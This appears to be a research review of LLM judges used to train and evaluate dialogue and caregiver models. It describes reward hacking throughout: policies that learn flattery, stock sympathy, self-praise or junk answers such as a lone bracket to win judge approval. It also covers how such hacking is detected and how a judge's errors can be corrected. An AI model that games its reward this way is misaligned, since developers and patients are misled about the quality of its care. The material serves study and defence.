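A weakness in the judge does no harm if the policy never produces the replies that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this to predict which weakness training would exploit. For each pattern of reply, they calculated its exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

*N* is the number of replies in each training step, *p* is the share of them that show the pattern, and *f* is the judge's false acceptance rate for that pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of bad replies of that type that the judge rewards at each step. The table gives invented figures for a caregiver model with 256 replies per step.

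| Habit | Share of replies | False acceptance rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sympathy in place of an answer | 20% | 15% | 7.7 |
| Repeating the patient's words | 4% | 60% | 6.1 |
| Several alternative replies in brackets | 0.1% | 95% | 0.2 |

A developer who tested only the judge would worry most about the brackets, but the policy would probably learn the stock sympathy first.

Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on maths problems, where a fixed program can check the answers. Some LLM judges wrongly accept a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution. The untrained policy produced such patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so they fine-tuned it to produce 14 of these patterns at chosen rates. They then trained it against seven judges in 36 main runs, including three controls without planted patterns.

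In all 12 runs where exploitation appeared, the pattern with the highest exposure spread first. The judge's false acceptance rate alone would have identified that pattern in six of these runs, and the policy's tendencies alone in two. When the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, they correctly predicted which pattern would spread first in three of four runs.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether training would exploit it. On hard problems, training exploited a judge with 97.9 per cent accuracy in all three runs. It exploited the model that judge was built from, which had 93.3 per cent accuracy, in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the less accurate one.

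Exploitation occurred only on hard problems because GRPO gives an accepted reply a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer replies in its group. If the judge accepts one reply in a group of eight, that reply gets an advantage of +2.65, but if it accepts six, each gets +0.58. In dialogue, GRPO may therefore reward flattery most with the most difficult patients, because few honest replies to them score well.

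This method would be harder to apply to dialogue because nobody can list every way to flatter a patient, whereas a program can detect a lone bracket. Hacking may also start more easily in dialogue, since long and polite replies are already common before training. That may be why the DailyDialog policy learned its hacks without anyone planting them.

Wang and colleagues instead built the weakness into the judge by adding a bonus to its score for one chosen feature, such as particular words, self-praise or good wishes. They kept the score without the bonus as a reference. The policy answered questions from HealthBench, the set of health conversations described earlier, or followed written instructions. It learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations.

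Reward hacking began earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. On health questions, good wishes began to spread after about 70 training steps, and self-praise only after about 460. In the instruction tasks, where good wishes are rare, they never spread. A model trained on care dialogue, where good replies are often warm, could therefore learn early in training to exploit a judge's bias towards warm phrases.

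### Noticing the problem during training

The training judge's scores rise whether the policy is improving or hacking, so developers need another signal to distinguish the two. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from a different model family regrade the policy's replies every 20 steps. A growing gap between the two judges' scores suggests hacking, provided that the second judge does not share the first one's bias. Wang and colleagues found that some of their hacked models hardly declined on a general benchmark graded by an LLM, possibly because that grader rewarded the same habits.

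Wang and colleagues also built an LLM agent that searches the training logs for changes between early and late replies. It had no access to the reference score or the planted bias, but it detected hacking in all six runs. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of them. A single reply full of good wishes looks harmless, and the change is visible only when it is compared with earlier replies. Because all six runs contained hacking, the test did not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

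Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a signal for when to stop training that needs no second judge. The policy writes replies with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers calculate how much less likely it would be to write the same replies without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted, and training can stop when the gap stops shrinking. In four runs on medical and science questions, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when a panel of three strong LLMs rated the policy highest, while a weak training judge's scores kept rising to the end or very near it. Because the signal takes the rubric as its standard, it probably cannot reveal a fault in the rubric.

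### Do stronger judges resist exploitation?

Training against an imperfect reward model can improve a dialogue model a lot. Most commercial chatbots were trained this way, and users generally prefer them to models that were not. *RubricArmor* (2026), a study of how to repair rubrics before training, cites a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that optimising a learned reward model lowers quality only beyond a certain point. Before that point, the policy may really be improving.

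Several of these studies also report gains. Wang and colleagues' policy improved from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench when trained without a planted bias, but fell to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. Echo-N1 beat its base model in 79.9 per cent of comparisons and succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, while the base model succeeded in none. But LLMs graded all these tests, and they also played the users in the simulated conversations.

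Blind human evaluation is better evidence, and the judge-trained models did badly on it in the DailyDialog study. The dementia study by Song and colleagues is more encouraging, since caregivers and experts found its trained policy and GPT-5.4 closely matched. But the judge's rewards explain only part of this result, because the rewards for single turns came from changes in the simulated patient's condition.

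Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Of the rubric criteria that the policy had newly met according to the training judge, they measured the share that a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the stronger judge and showed no upward trend. The policy trained with the weak judge reached its highest HealthBench score at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the stronger judge improved until the end of training.

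The stronger judge resisted exploitation, at least for the length of this training. It made the same kinds of mistakes as the weak judge, such as passing a two-part criterion when the reply met only one part, but about one-seventh as many.

A larger judge is not necessarily harder to exploit. In the maths study, a judge with only 0.5 billion parameters almost never accepted a junk answer, and no run exploited it. Lyu and colleagues also found that the time before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. By that rule, halving the false acceptance rate for a pattern would about double the time before it spread. A better judge therefore mainly delays exploitation, which is enough if training ends before exploitation begins.

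Gandhi and colleagues report that their policy's tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. But they never trained the policy against Claude, so this shows only that tricks learned on one judge transfer poorly to another. Training against Claude might have produced different tricks.

A stronger judge also cannot make up for a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, then asked the panel of three models to compare it with the untrained policy. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 per cent without it. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by about 1.1 points, but conciseness had fallen by 2.9, relevance by 1.1 and factual correctness by 0.9. This is probably because about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies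 for including something, and less than 9 per cent for avoiding faults or getting facts right. No people took part in this comparison, but the over-long replies in the DailyDialog study fit the same explanation.

The dementia rubric in the first section is better balanced, with 5 of its 12 points depending on things to avoid. But it gives the caregiver as many points for postponing the tablets as for making progress with them, and postponing is usually easier. A policy could learn to put off every task, and even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would give it full marks each time.

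## How far can a judge's errors distort a comparison, and can they be corrected?

Developers often check whether training has helped by having the judge score conversations from before and after it and comparing the two success rates. The judge's errors on the two sets cancel out only in part, and only if it errs at the same rates on both.

Let *p* be a model's true success rate, TPR the judge's true acceptance rate and FPR its false acceptance rate (the letters stand for true and false positive rate). The judge passes a share TPR of the successes and a share FPR of the failures, so the judged success rate *q* is

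$$q = \text{TPR} \cdot p + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - p) = \text{FPR} + Jp$$

where *J* is the Youden index, TPR minus FPR. If the error rates are the same for an old and a new model, the FPR terms cancel and the true gap shrinks by the factor *J*:

$$q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{old}} = J\,(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose an old caregiver model succeeds in 50 per cent of conversations and a new one in 60 per cent. The judge passes 90 per cent of successes and 30 per cent of failures, so *J*, the difference between those two rates, is 0.6, and the ten-point improvement shrinks to six points in the judge's scores. The judge still ranks the new model higher, but a developer would need about 2.6 times as many conversations to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence.

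Now suppose the new model's patients more often accept tacitly, like the woman who answered "two sugars", and the judge misses more of these successes. The judge's true acceptance rate for the new model falls to 0.75, and the new model now appears three points worse even though it is better.

| | Old model | New model, same error rates | New model, more missed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 60% | 60% |
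| True acceptance rate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| False acceptance rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Judged success rate | 60% | 66% | 57% |
| Judged gap from old model | – | +6 points | −3 points |

Here the true acceptance rate has to fall by more than 10 points to reverse the comparison. If the models succeeded in 50 and 52 per cent of conversations, a fall of 2.4 points would be enough.

Changes in a judge's error rates can also make a model appear to improve when it has not. If the true success rate stays at 50 per cent but the false acceptance rate rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the judged success rate rises from 60 to 70 per cent, the same increase that a policy would produce by learning to exploit its judge.

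### Correcting the judged rate

Solving the first formula for *p* gives a correction:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

The Rogan–Gladen estimator dates from 1978 and estimates how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using it for LLM judges. Experts label some conversations to measure the judge's error rates, and the formula uses those rates to correct the success rate calculated from the judge's verdicts on the rest.

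In the example, correcting with the new model's own error rates gives the true figure, (0.57 − 0.30) / 0.45, or 60 per cent. Measuring those rates requires new expert labels for every new model, so evaluators may reuse the old model's rates instead. The estimate is then (0.57 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 45 per cent, which puts the new model five points behind the old one. The uncorrected scores put it only three points behind, and it is actually ten points ahead, so correcting with the old rates makes the error larger.

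Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives the general rule. Let *D* be the true gap, *J* the old model's Youden index, and δ the part of the new model's judged rate that comes from the change in error rates:

$$\delta = \Delta\text{TPR} \cdot p_{\text{new}} + \Delta\text{FPR} \cdot (1 - p_{\text{new}})$$

The error in the comparison is then

$$\text{uncorrected: } \delta - (1 - J)D \qquad\qquad \text{corrected with old rates: } \frac{\delta}{J}$$

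In the example, δ is −9 points and shrinkage subtracts another 4, for an error of −13. The correction removes the shrinkage but enlarges the −9 to −15. When two models are close, there is almost no shrinkage to remove, so reusing old error rates mostly magnifies the effect of any change in those rates.

The correction also requires a judge that does better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, because otherwise *J* is zero or negative. It needs enough labels of both kinds, too. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether titles recommended by LLMs exist in a catalogue. One film dataset had only three labelled titles from outside the catalogue, and three of that dataset's four corrected rates were below zero.

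The correction also cannot recover defects that the judge never flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for multi-turn transaction agents in commercial use. In one batch, the judge reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23.

### Customer service: a reversed comparison

Li used tau-bench, a set of customer-service tasks whose reward depends on the final state of a database, to test how much a judge's error rates vary between the models it judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had each attempted 155 tasks (47 for an airline and 108 for a shop) four times. Four newer models judged all 1,240 conversations.

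The judges were poor at telling successful conversations from failed ones. Their published error rates imply Youden indices of about 0.47 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and 0.14 for GPT-6 Sol. All four judges' error rates also differed between the two agents, Claude and GPT-4o. Three judges accepted Claude's failed conversations 17 to 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4o's on the same tasks. GPT-6 Sol instead recognised Claude's successes 23 points less often than GPT-4o's.

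Claude succeeded on 71.1 per cent of the shop's tasks and GPT-4o on 62.0 per cent, according to the database. Three judges also rated Claude higher but overstated the gap, at 11 to 21 points. GPT-6 Sol put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 11.8 to 24.1, so a developer who relied on it would have confidently chosen the worse agent. GPT-6 Sol's Youden index on these tasks was only 0.11, so even with the same error rates for both agents, it would have measured the nine-point gap as about one point.

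The reversal seems to come from Claude's habit of calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn, which the tau-bench policies forbid. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, on average 7.4 times in each successful shop conversation, compared with 0.5 times for GPT-4o. These violations do not affect the database reward, but the judge was instructed to assess whether the agent had followed the policy.

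GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations, citing this rule in about 111 of them (31.7 per cent). It never cited the rule when rejecting GPT-4o's successes. The published success rates imply that it rejected about 90 per cent of Claude's successes and 68 per cent of GPT-4o's. If it had accepted those 111, it would have rejected about 61 per cent of Claude's successes, so the rule could account for the whole difference. However, Li looked for this explanation only after seeing the results, and a judge's stated reason may not be what decided its verdict.

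GPT-6 Sol was measuring the wrong thing if the developer cares only about the customer's order. If the rule also matters, the judge detected something that the reward did not measure. Li advises deciding what matters before correcting anything.

When Li corrected one agent's judged success rate using the judge's error rates on the other agent, the comparison became less accurate in all 16 cases (four judges, two domains and both directions). In the shop tasks, 75 per cent of the corrected success rates were below 0 or above 100 per cent.

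### Coding: upgrades that tests cannot confirm

The two customer-service agents are unrelated models, but Li's coding data include successive versions of the same product. Comparing those versions is closer to comparing a policy before and after training. The data come from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent writes a patch for a reported software fault and a program runs tests on it. Li took 35 public entries and chose 20 pairs of versions in advance. Three judges read the fault report and the patch for 250 tasks. An outage kept Claude Opus 5.5 from finishing, so Li excluded it from the main analysis.

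On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Eight further entries built on different software showed the same pattern, but they were tested on the same 250 tasks. If this also holds in dialogue, a judge will accept a larger share of a policy's failures as the policy improves, and part of any judged improvement will be false. Three of the four customer-service judges fit that pattern, but they were tested on only two agents, which is too few to establish it.

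Li also ran a randomised test of whether the agents' closing messages led the judges to accept bad patches. Adding an agent's message to the judge's prompt made no measurable difference to false acceptance.

The judges ranked the 35 agents fairly well overall, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79, but were less reliable on close pairs. Across 60 comparisons, they reported eight improvements that the tests did not confirm and missed three that the tests detected. Some of the eight may be real, since six also had a positive difference in the tests. One probably is not, because GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol judged Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be 8.0 and 9.6 points better in a new configuration, but its tested success rate fell by 0.4 points.

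The table shows the average error in a comparison, in percentage points, with and without reused error rates. It includes Li's third dataset, which contains 1,106 expert-labelled attempts at web-browsing tasks.

| Data | Judge alone | Corrected with another model's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service, airline | about 7 | 28 |
| Customer service, shop | about 11 | 46 |
| Coding | 3.8 | 19.5 |
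| Web browsing | 4.3 | 6.7 |

Some of this added error is ordinary noise, which the correction also divides by *J*. In simulated coding data where the judge had the same error rates for all agents, reusing error rates still multiplied the error by about 1.7 on average. The observed factor was 5.2, so most of the added error seems to come from real differences in the judges' error rates across agents.

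These results need independent confirmation. Li is the only author and registered the plan in a private repository, so nobody else can verify when it was written. The judges' verdicts and the code are not public either. Tests sometimes reject correct patches, and a planned review of 489 patches by two people had not produced any labels. Li also had substantial help with the design, analysis and writing from GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges under test.

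### Combining judge scores with expert labels

Prediction-powered inference starts from expert labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. Experts label a small random sample of the new model's conversations, and the judge scores that sample and a much larger set. The estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(q_{\text{large}} - q_{\text{sample}})$$

where *ȳ* is the experts' success rate in the sample, the two *q*'s are the judge's success rates in the large set and the sample, and λ is the weight given to the judge.

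Suppose experts find 58 successes in 100 conversations. The judge passes 63 of the same 100 and 66 per cent of a larger set, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than usual. With a λ of 0.64, the estimate rises from 58 to about 60 per cent. An overly lenient judge inflates both pass rates, so subtracting one from the other removes the bias. The method therefore stays valid even if the judge scores the new model differently from the old one, provided the expert labels come from the new model.

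A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the best value for yes-or-no verdicts:

$$\lambda \approx \frac{J\,p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

As *J* approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate comes to rely on the expert labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen formula instead divides by *J*, so its estimate becomes more erratic. Fiedler also shows that using PPI++ with another model's labels forces λ to equal 1/*J*, which makes PPI++ the same as the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

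Fiedler compared the methods on questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, had a Youden index of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
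| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, labels from each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only PPI++ identified the better model, but it overstated that model's lead by ten points. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equal, the judge's Youden indices looked acceptable and did not clearly differ between the models. The judge and the shared correction still showed Qwen as clearly better, while PPI++ correctly showed no clear difference.

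How many labels the method saves depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. With an unlimited supply of judged conversations, *n* labels are worth

$$\frac{n}{1 - \rho^2}$$

In the worked example, ρ is about 0.62 when the judge estimates the new model's success rate, so 100 labels are worth about 163. ρ would have to reach 0.71 for the labels to be worth twice their number.

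The savings are smaller when comparing two models. The relevant ρ is then the correlation, across tasks, between the judged difference and the true difference. Two versions of a model usually succeed and fail on the same tasks, so only the minority of tasks where their outcomes differ show which is better. The table applies the formula to the median correlations in Li's data.

| Comparison | Correlation ρ | What 100 labelled pairs are worth |
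|---|---|---|
| Customer service, shop | 0.14 | 102 |
| Customer service, airline | 0.19 | 104 |
| Coding | 0.21 | 105 |
| Web browsing | 0.46 | 127 |

The benefit in practice was similarly small. With 80 labelled coding tasks, adding the judge's scores to the test results narrowed the 95 per cent interval for the gap between two versions by 5 per cent, from 14.9 to 14.2 points. With 40 shop tasks in customer service, the interval narrowed from 17.3 to 16.7 points. When the judge's weight was not tuned, the coding interval widened to 19.8 points, which is worse than using no judge.

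Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed far more than using the judge does. If the versions' outcomes have a correlation *r* across tasks, this pairing reduces the number by roughly a fraction *r*. In the coding data *r* was about 0.6, so paired tests needed about 60 per cent fewer tasks than separate samples would have.

### When the judge itself changes

Replacing the judge can also change scores, even when the conversations stay the same. Yang and colleagues used four datasets to test upgrades from smaller to larger Qwen3 models and through successive releases of MiniMax. Only two of the 18 steps made a reliable difference, both from the smallest Qwen3 judge to the next size up. Across the full range of Qwen3 sizes, accuracy rose from 46 to 68 per cent on LLMBar but went from 78 to 77 per cent on PandaLM, another set of comparisons. No judge was best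 on all four datasets. An upgrade that helps on one kind of conversation may therefore not help on another.

Checking a new judge still takes less expert work than checking a new policy, which produces new conversations that experts have to label. A developer can measure the new judge's error rates by running it on the conversations that experts have already labelled.

A statistical correction also assumes that the judge measures the right thing but measures it imperfectly. Choi and colleagues separate these problems with item response theory, a method from exam design. They give each conversation a hidden quality θ and model the chance that the judge awards at least score *k* as

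$$P(\text{score} \geq k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)}}$$

The threshold β_k is the quality at which a conversation has an even chance of scoring *k* or higher, and α measures how sharply the judge separates good conversations from bad ones. A strict judge has high thresholds, and a correction can adjust for them. If α is low, a correction can do little because the scores contain little information about quality.

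Their results differ by criterion. On TopicalChat, a set of everyday conversations, they estimated the share of variation in measured quality that was real rather than estimation error. For understandability, this share was 0.34 to 0.53 across all seven judges, well below the conventional minimum of 0.7. For coherence, it was 0.79 to 0.86. Understandability was scored yes or no, and its low figures may partly reflect that most of the conversations were easy to understand. A high figure also doesn't prove that a judge is accurate, because the method estimates quality from the judge's own scores.

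Comparing the judges with people is more revealing. When human ratings of the coherence of summaries rose, every judge's estimate rose too, though by different amounts. Developers can correct this difference in scale. On image quality, some judges' estimates levelled off or fell as human ratings rose, which suggests that those judges were assessing something else. GPT-6 Sol's objection to Claude's tool calls is a similar problem. Developers could use new labels to correct Claude's average success rate, but not to identify which of its conversations deserved to pass.

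### Auditing a judge during training

Neither the Rogan–Gladen formula nor prediction-powered inference improves the reward itself. Applying the formula subtracts one constant from every score and divides by another, and GRPO's normalisation cancels both. Prediction-powered inference estimates only an average. But expert labels can still show when to stop training or repair the judge.

For the caregiver model, a developer could keep 300 scenarios out of training. At each audit, the current policy and the last audited version would each have one conversation per scenario, and the judge would score all 600 conversations. Experts would then read both conversations from 100 of the scenarios.

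The developer should choose these scenarios at random. When Li instead selected coding tasks where the judge found a difference between the two versions, the interval was 15.0 points wide, slightly more than with random selection. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on prediction-powered inference assumes that earlier results do not influence which items people label.

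The experts should not know which version they are reading or what the judge decided. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which draws people towards agreeing with it.

Experts would mark each criterion separately. One criterion might be whether the caregiver postponed the tablets to a named time and the patient tacitly accepted this. The developer can then calculate the judge's two acceptance rates for each criterion and each version. If the policy has learned to say "we'll do it later" without naming a time, and the judge accepts this, the false acceptance rate will rise on that criterion and stay the same on the others.

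Estimating how often a judge misses a fault takes more labelled conversations when the fault is rare. If only 10 of 100 conversations fail a criterion and the judge passes 3 of those 10, its actual false acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent.

To test whether the policy has improved, the developer would subtract the earlier version's result from the current one's on each scenario and average the differences, using PPI++ to add whatever information the judge's scores provide. Li suggests at least 40 tasks, because the confidence intervals become too narrow with fewer. If the two versions' outcomes differ in a quarter of scenarios, even 100 pairs would reliably detect only a gap of about 13 or 14 points. By Li's estimate, detecting a five-point gap would take 778 pairs without a judge and 613 with one as informative as the web-browsing judges. An audit of this size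 can therefore catch a badly failing judge but cannot confirm a small improvement.

The developer should repeat the audit at set points in training and whenever the judge's scores rise unusually fast. Fiedler recommends reporting the Youden index for each model and the difference between the indices, with its interval. If the difference is clearly not zero, the judged improvement is unreliable, and the developer should fix the criterion or the judge before continuing training.

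Conversations from earlier audits remain useful for checking whether a provider has changed the judge. When Li resubmitted 100 coding patches with the same prompts, the three judges repeated their earlier verdicts on 86 to 91 of them. But old conversations cannot reveal mistakes that the judge makes only on the new policy's replies.

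## Can a judge be made more reliable, and at what cost?

The corrections in the previous section correct the average verdict but don't change individual verdicts. Improving the reward requires a better judge, more verdicts on each conversation, or something to check the verdicts against. Each of these takes money or expert time, and training needs so many verdicts that even small amounts per verdict add up.

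### Counting and pricing the calls

Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 scenarios, and the policy produces N = 8 trajectories for each, with T = 10 turns of its own in each trajectory. Scoring each trajectory once takes N judge calls per scenario, or 8,000 per pass through the scenarios. Scoring every turn takes N × T calls per scenario, or 80,000 per pass. The training methods MAPO and Doctor-R1 score each turn with an external judge, while Song and colleagues avoid the extra judge calls.

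Pairwise comparison also takes many calls to the judge. Eight conversations make 28 pairs, so each scenario takes 56 calls if the judge sees every pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first answer.

The amount of text grows almost as fast as the number of calls, because a judge scoring the ninth turn has to read the eight before it. If the judge's prompt has *P* tokens and each exchange adds *L*, the judge reads this much per scenario:

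$$\text{whole conversations: } N(P + TL) \qquad\qquad \text{every turn: } NT\left(P + \frac{T+1}{2}L\right)$$

*aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) uses a prompt of about 5,000 tokens to score the psychological safety of chatbots. With a prompt that long and 150 tokens per exchange, one pass takes 52 million tokens when scoring whole conversations and 466 million when scoring every turn. A 500-token rubric reduces these totals to 16 million and 106 million.

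The best guide to prices is what researchers have actually paid. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare pairs of multi-turn conversations, at prices from around May 2026. A comparison cost $0.0023 with Gemma 4 31B, a model with public weights, and more than ten times as much with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table applies those prices to every kind of call, so its figures are rough, because a comparison includes two transcripts and rubrics vary in length.

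| What the judge scores | Calls per pass | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation once | 8,000 | $18 | over $184 |
| Every pair, in both orders | 56,000 | $129 | over $1,288 |
| Every turn | 80,000 | $184 | over $1,840 |

A developer could get a much better verdict on each conversation for slightly more than a cheap verdict on every turn would cost. Tang and colleagues rate judges on a chess-style scale, where Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Gemma by 264 points. That lead means Gemini has about an 82 per cent chance of getting a comparison right when Gemma has an even chance.

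Time may matter more than money. Gemini wrote an average of 1,723 tokens per comparison, and many mid-ranked judges wrote 7,000 to 10,000. If a provider generates 100 tokens a second per call and accepts 100 calls at once, Gemini would need about 23 minutes for 8,000 verdicts and almost four hours for 80,000. GRPO cannot calculate any advantage until it has all the scores in a group, so expensive training hardware may sit idle while it waits. Rate limits were one reason Gandhi and colleagues replaced Claude with a much weaker judge.

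A single call can also return a separate score for each turn, which keeps the number of calls at 8,000. The judge would then see how the patient reacted to each reply, but it would have to find the faulty turn in a full transcript.

### Finer rubrics and better prompts

Specific criteria seem to help most when they supply knowledge the judge lacks, as in the medical studies where the prompt included the diagnosis or the safe advice. Someone qualified has to write the criteria for each scenario. If the judge answers each of six criteria in a separate call, the 8,000 calls become 48,000.

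A judge can also be given the right criterion and fail to apply it. Keeman and Keeman used a rubric that caps empathy at 3 out of 5 for replies that only perform warmth. Where the judges and a psychologist differed most, the judges gave such replies a 4 or 5, and the psychologist gave them a 1 or 2. More detail in the rubric would probably not change this, because the instruction was already there.

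Tang and colleagues tested whether better prompting could make a judge more reliable. Claude Opus 4.7 had done surprisingly badly as a judge, so they studied its mistakes and wrote four new prompts. One added hints about the types of flaw, and the others added explicit comparison, decision rules or step-by-step reasoning. None brought Opus 4.7 up to the accuracy that Sonnet 4.6 or the older Opus 4.6 reached with the default prompt. The researchers conclude that prompting cannot close a gap in capability and that developers should change judges instead.

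That conclusion may be too strong. GPT-5.5 wrote the original conversations. When Opus 4.7 wrote a new set, its rank as a judge rose from 11th to 3rd, while the other judges, apart from GPT-5.5, kept almost the same order. Opus 4.7 also wrote only 549 tokens per comparison, and the researchers suspect that it deliberated too little. Allowing more reasoning might therefore help more than adding another rule to the prompt, but it would use more tokens.

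### Panels of judges

A panel of three models requires three times as many calls as a single judge. Keeman and Keeman had three models judge 3,000 chatbot messages from simulated conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. They compared the scores with a psychologist's ratings of 173 of the messages. The table gives intraclass correlations, which are 1 when scores are identical. Unlike ordinary correlations, they also fall when one rater is consistently stricter than the other.

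| Criterion (approximate number of rated messages) | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (173) | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Consistent tone (173) | 0.00 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Boundaries (109) | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Emotional complexity (52) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Safe advice (24) | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
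| Crisis handling (11) | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The average came first or second on every criterion in the table, which no single judge did. Keeman and Keeman call this kind of averaging unsafe, but these results suggest it is a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't know which judge to trust. In the study of chatbots and psychosis discussed earlier, the jury's kappa was 0.74, close to its best member's 0.75.

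The stronger objection to averaging the judges' scores is that it can hide rare, dangerous replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the handling of a crisis as a failure in 9.7 per cent of the relevant messages, compared with 26.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini and 30.8 per cent for Claude. In one conversation, a user was holding blades, and the chatbot replied warmly but did not involve the parent who was there or suggest any other help. Gemini gave the reply full marks for empathy and crisis handling, which helped lift the panel's average for crisis handling above 3 out of 5. For faults like this, it would be safer to act on the strictest judge's score than on the average, although this would produce more false alarms.

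Panels also help less than one would expect because their members make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues instead assume that the probability of a correct vote varies from one item to the next. It may be nearly 1 on an easy comparison and nearly 0 on one that misleads the judge every time. If *p* is the average accuracy and ρ the correlation between errors, their model implies that a majority of three improves on a single vote by

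$$\text{gain} = p(1-p)(2p-1)\,\frac{(1-\rho)^2}{1+\rho}$$

The table applies the model to judges that are right 80 per cent of the time.

| Correlation between errors | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.3 | 83.6% | 85.0% |
| 0.7 | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

When Yang and colleagues asked the same MiniMax judge repeatedly, the correlation between its errors was 0.66 to 0.71, compared with about 0.95 for Qwen3, as mentioned earlier. At those values, four extra calls add less than one percentage point of accuracy. The statistical model predicted the accuracy of such juries to within two points, whereas assuming independent errors typically overestimated the change by eight or nine points. Juries of different LLMs also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. If the judges are right less than half the time, voting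 lowers accuracy.

Qwen3-4B's final accuracy on LLMBar, the set of difficult comparisons described earlier, was 24 points higher after it debated with another judge, GLM-5.1, and the pair reached 89.7 per cent. But GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0 per cent, so a single call to it would have been about as accurate as the debate. The researchers warn that they did not log when the program replaced an unreadable verdict with a default, so some of the apparent improvement may come from those replacements.

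### Small judges trained for one field

A developer could pay for expertise once and train a small judge on it. Keeman and Keeman trained Gemma 4 26B this way, using under 2,800 examples and less than five hours on one data-centre GPU. The judge runs on a well-equipped desktop computer, so confidential transcripts need not leave the building, which is an advantage in healthcare whatever the judge's accuracy.

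The psychologist's ratings and comments guided how much weight each of the three larger judges got on each criterion. For empathy, for example, Claude counted for 60 per cent, GPT-5.4 mini for 25 and Gemini for 15. He did not correct the training examples, although the paper describes the judge as psychologist-corrected. The small judge then learned to reproduce the weighted scores. The table shows how closely it matched them before and after training.

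| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (intraclass correlation) | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Empathy (intraclass correlation) | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Crisis handling (intraclass correlation) | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Boundaries (intraclass correlation) | 0.78 | 0.735 |
| Safe advice (intraclass correlation) | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Whether there is a crisis (kappa) | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Share of failures caught | 22% | 49% |

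The trained judge's gains are probably overstated, since the 3,000 test messages appear to include those used for training. The gains also measure agreement with the blend of larger judges, not with the psychologist. Claude and GPT-5.4 mini each agreed with the blend at about 0.82, higher than the trained judge's 0.75, though both had contributed to the blend. The paper's own figures therefore conflict with its claim that the small judge is more faithful than any single frontier model.

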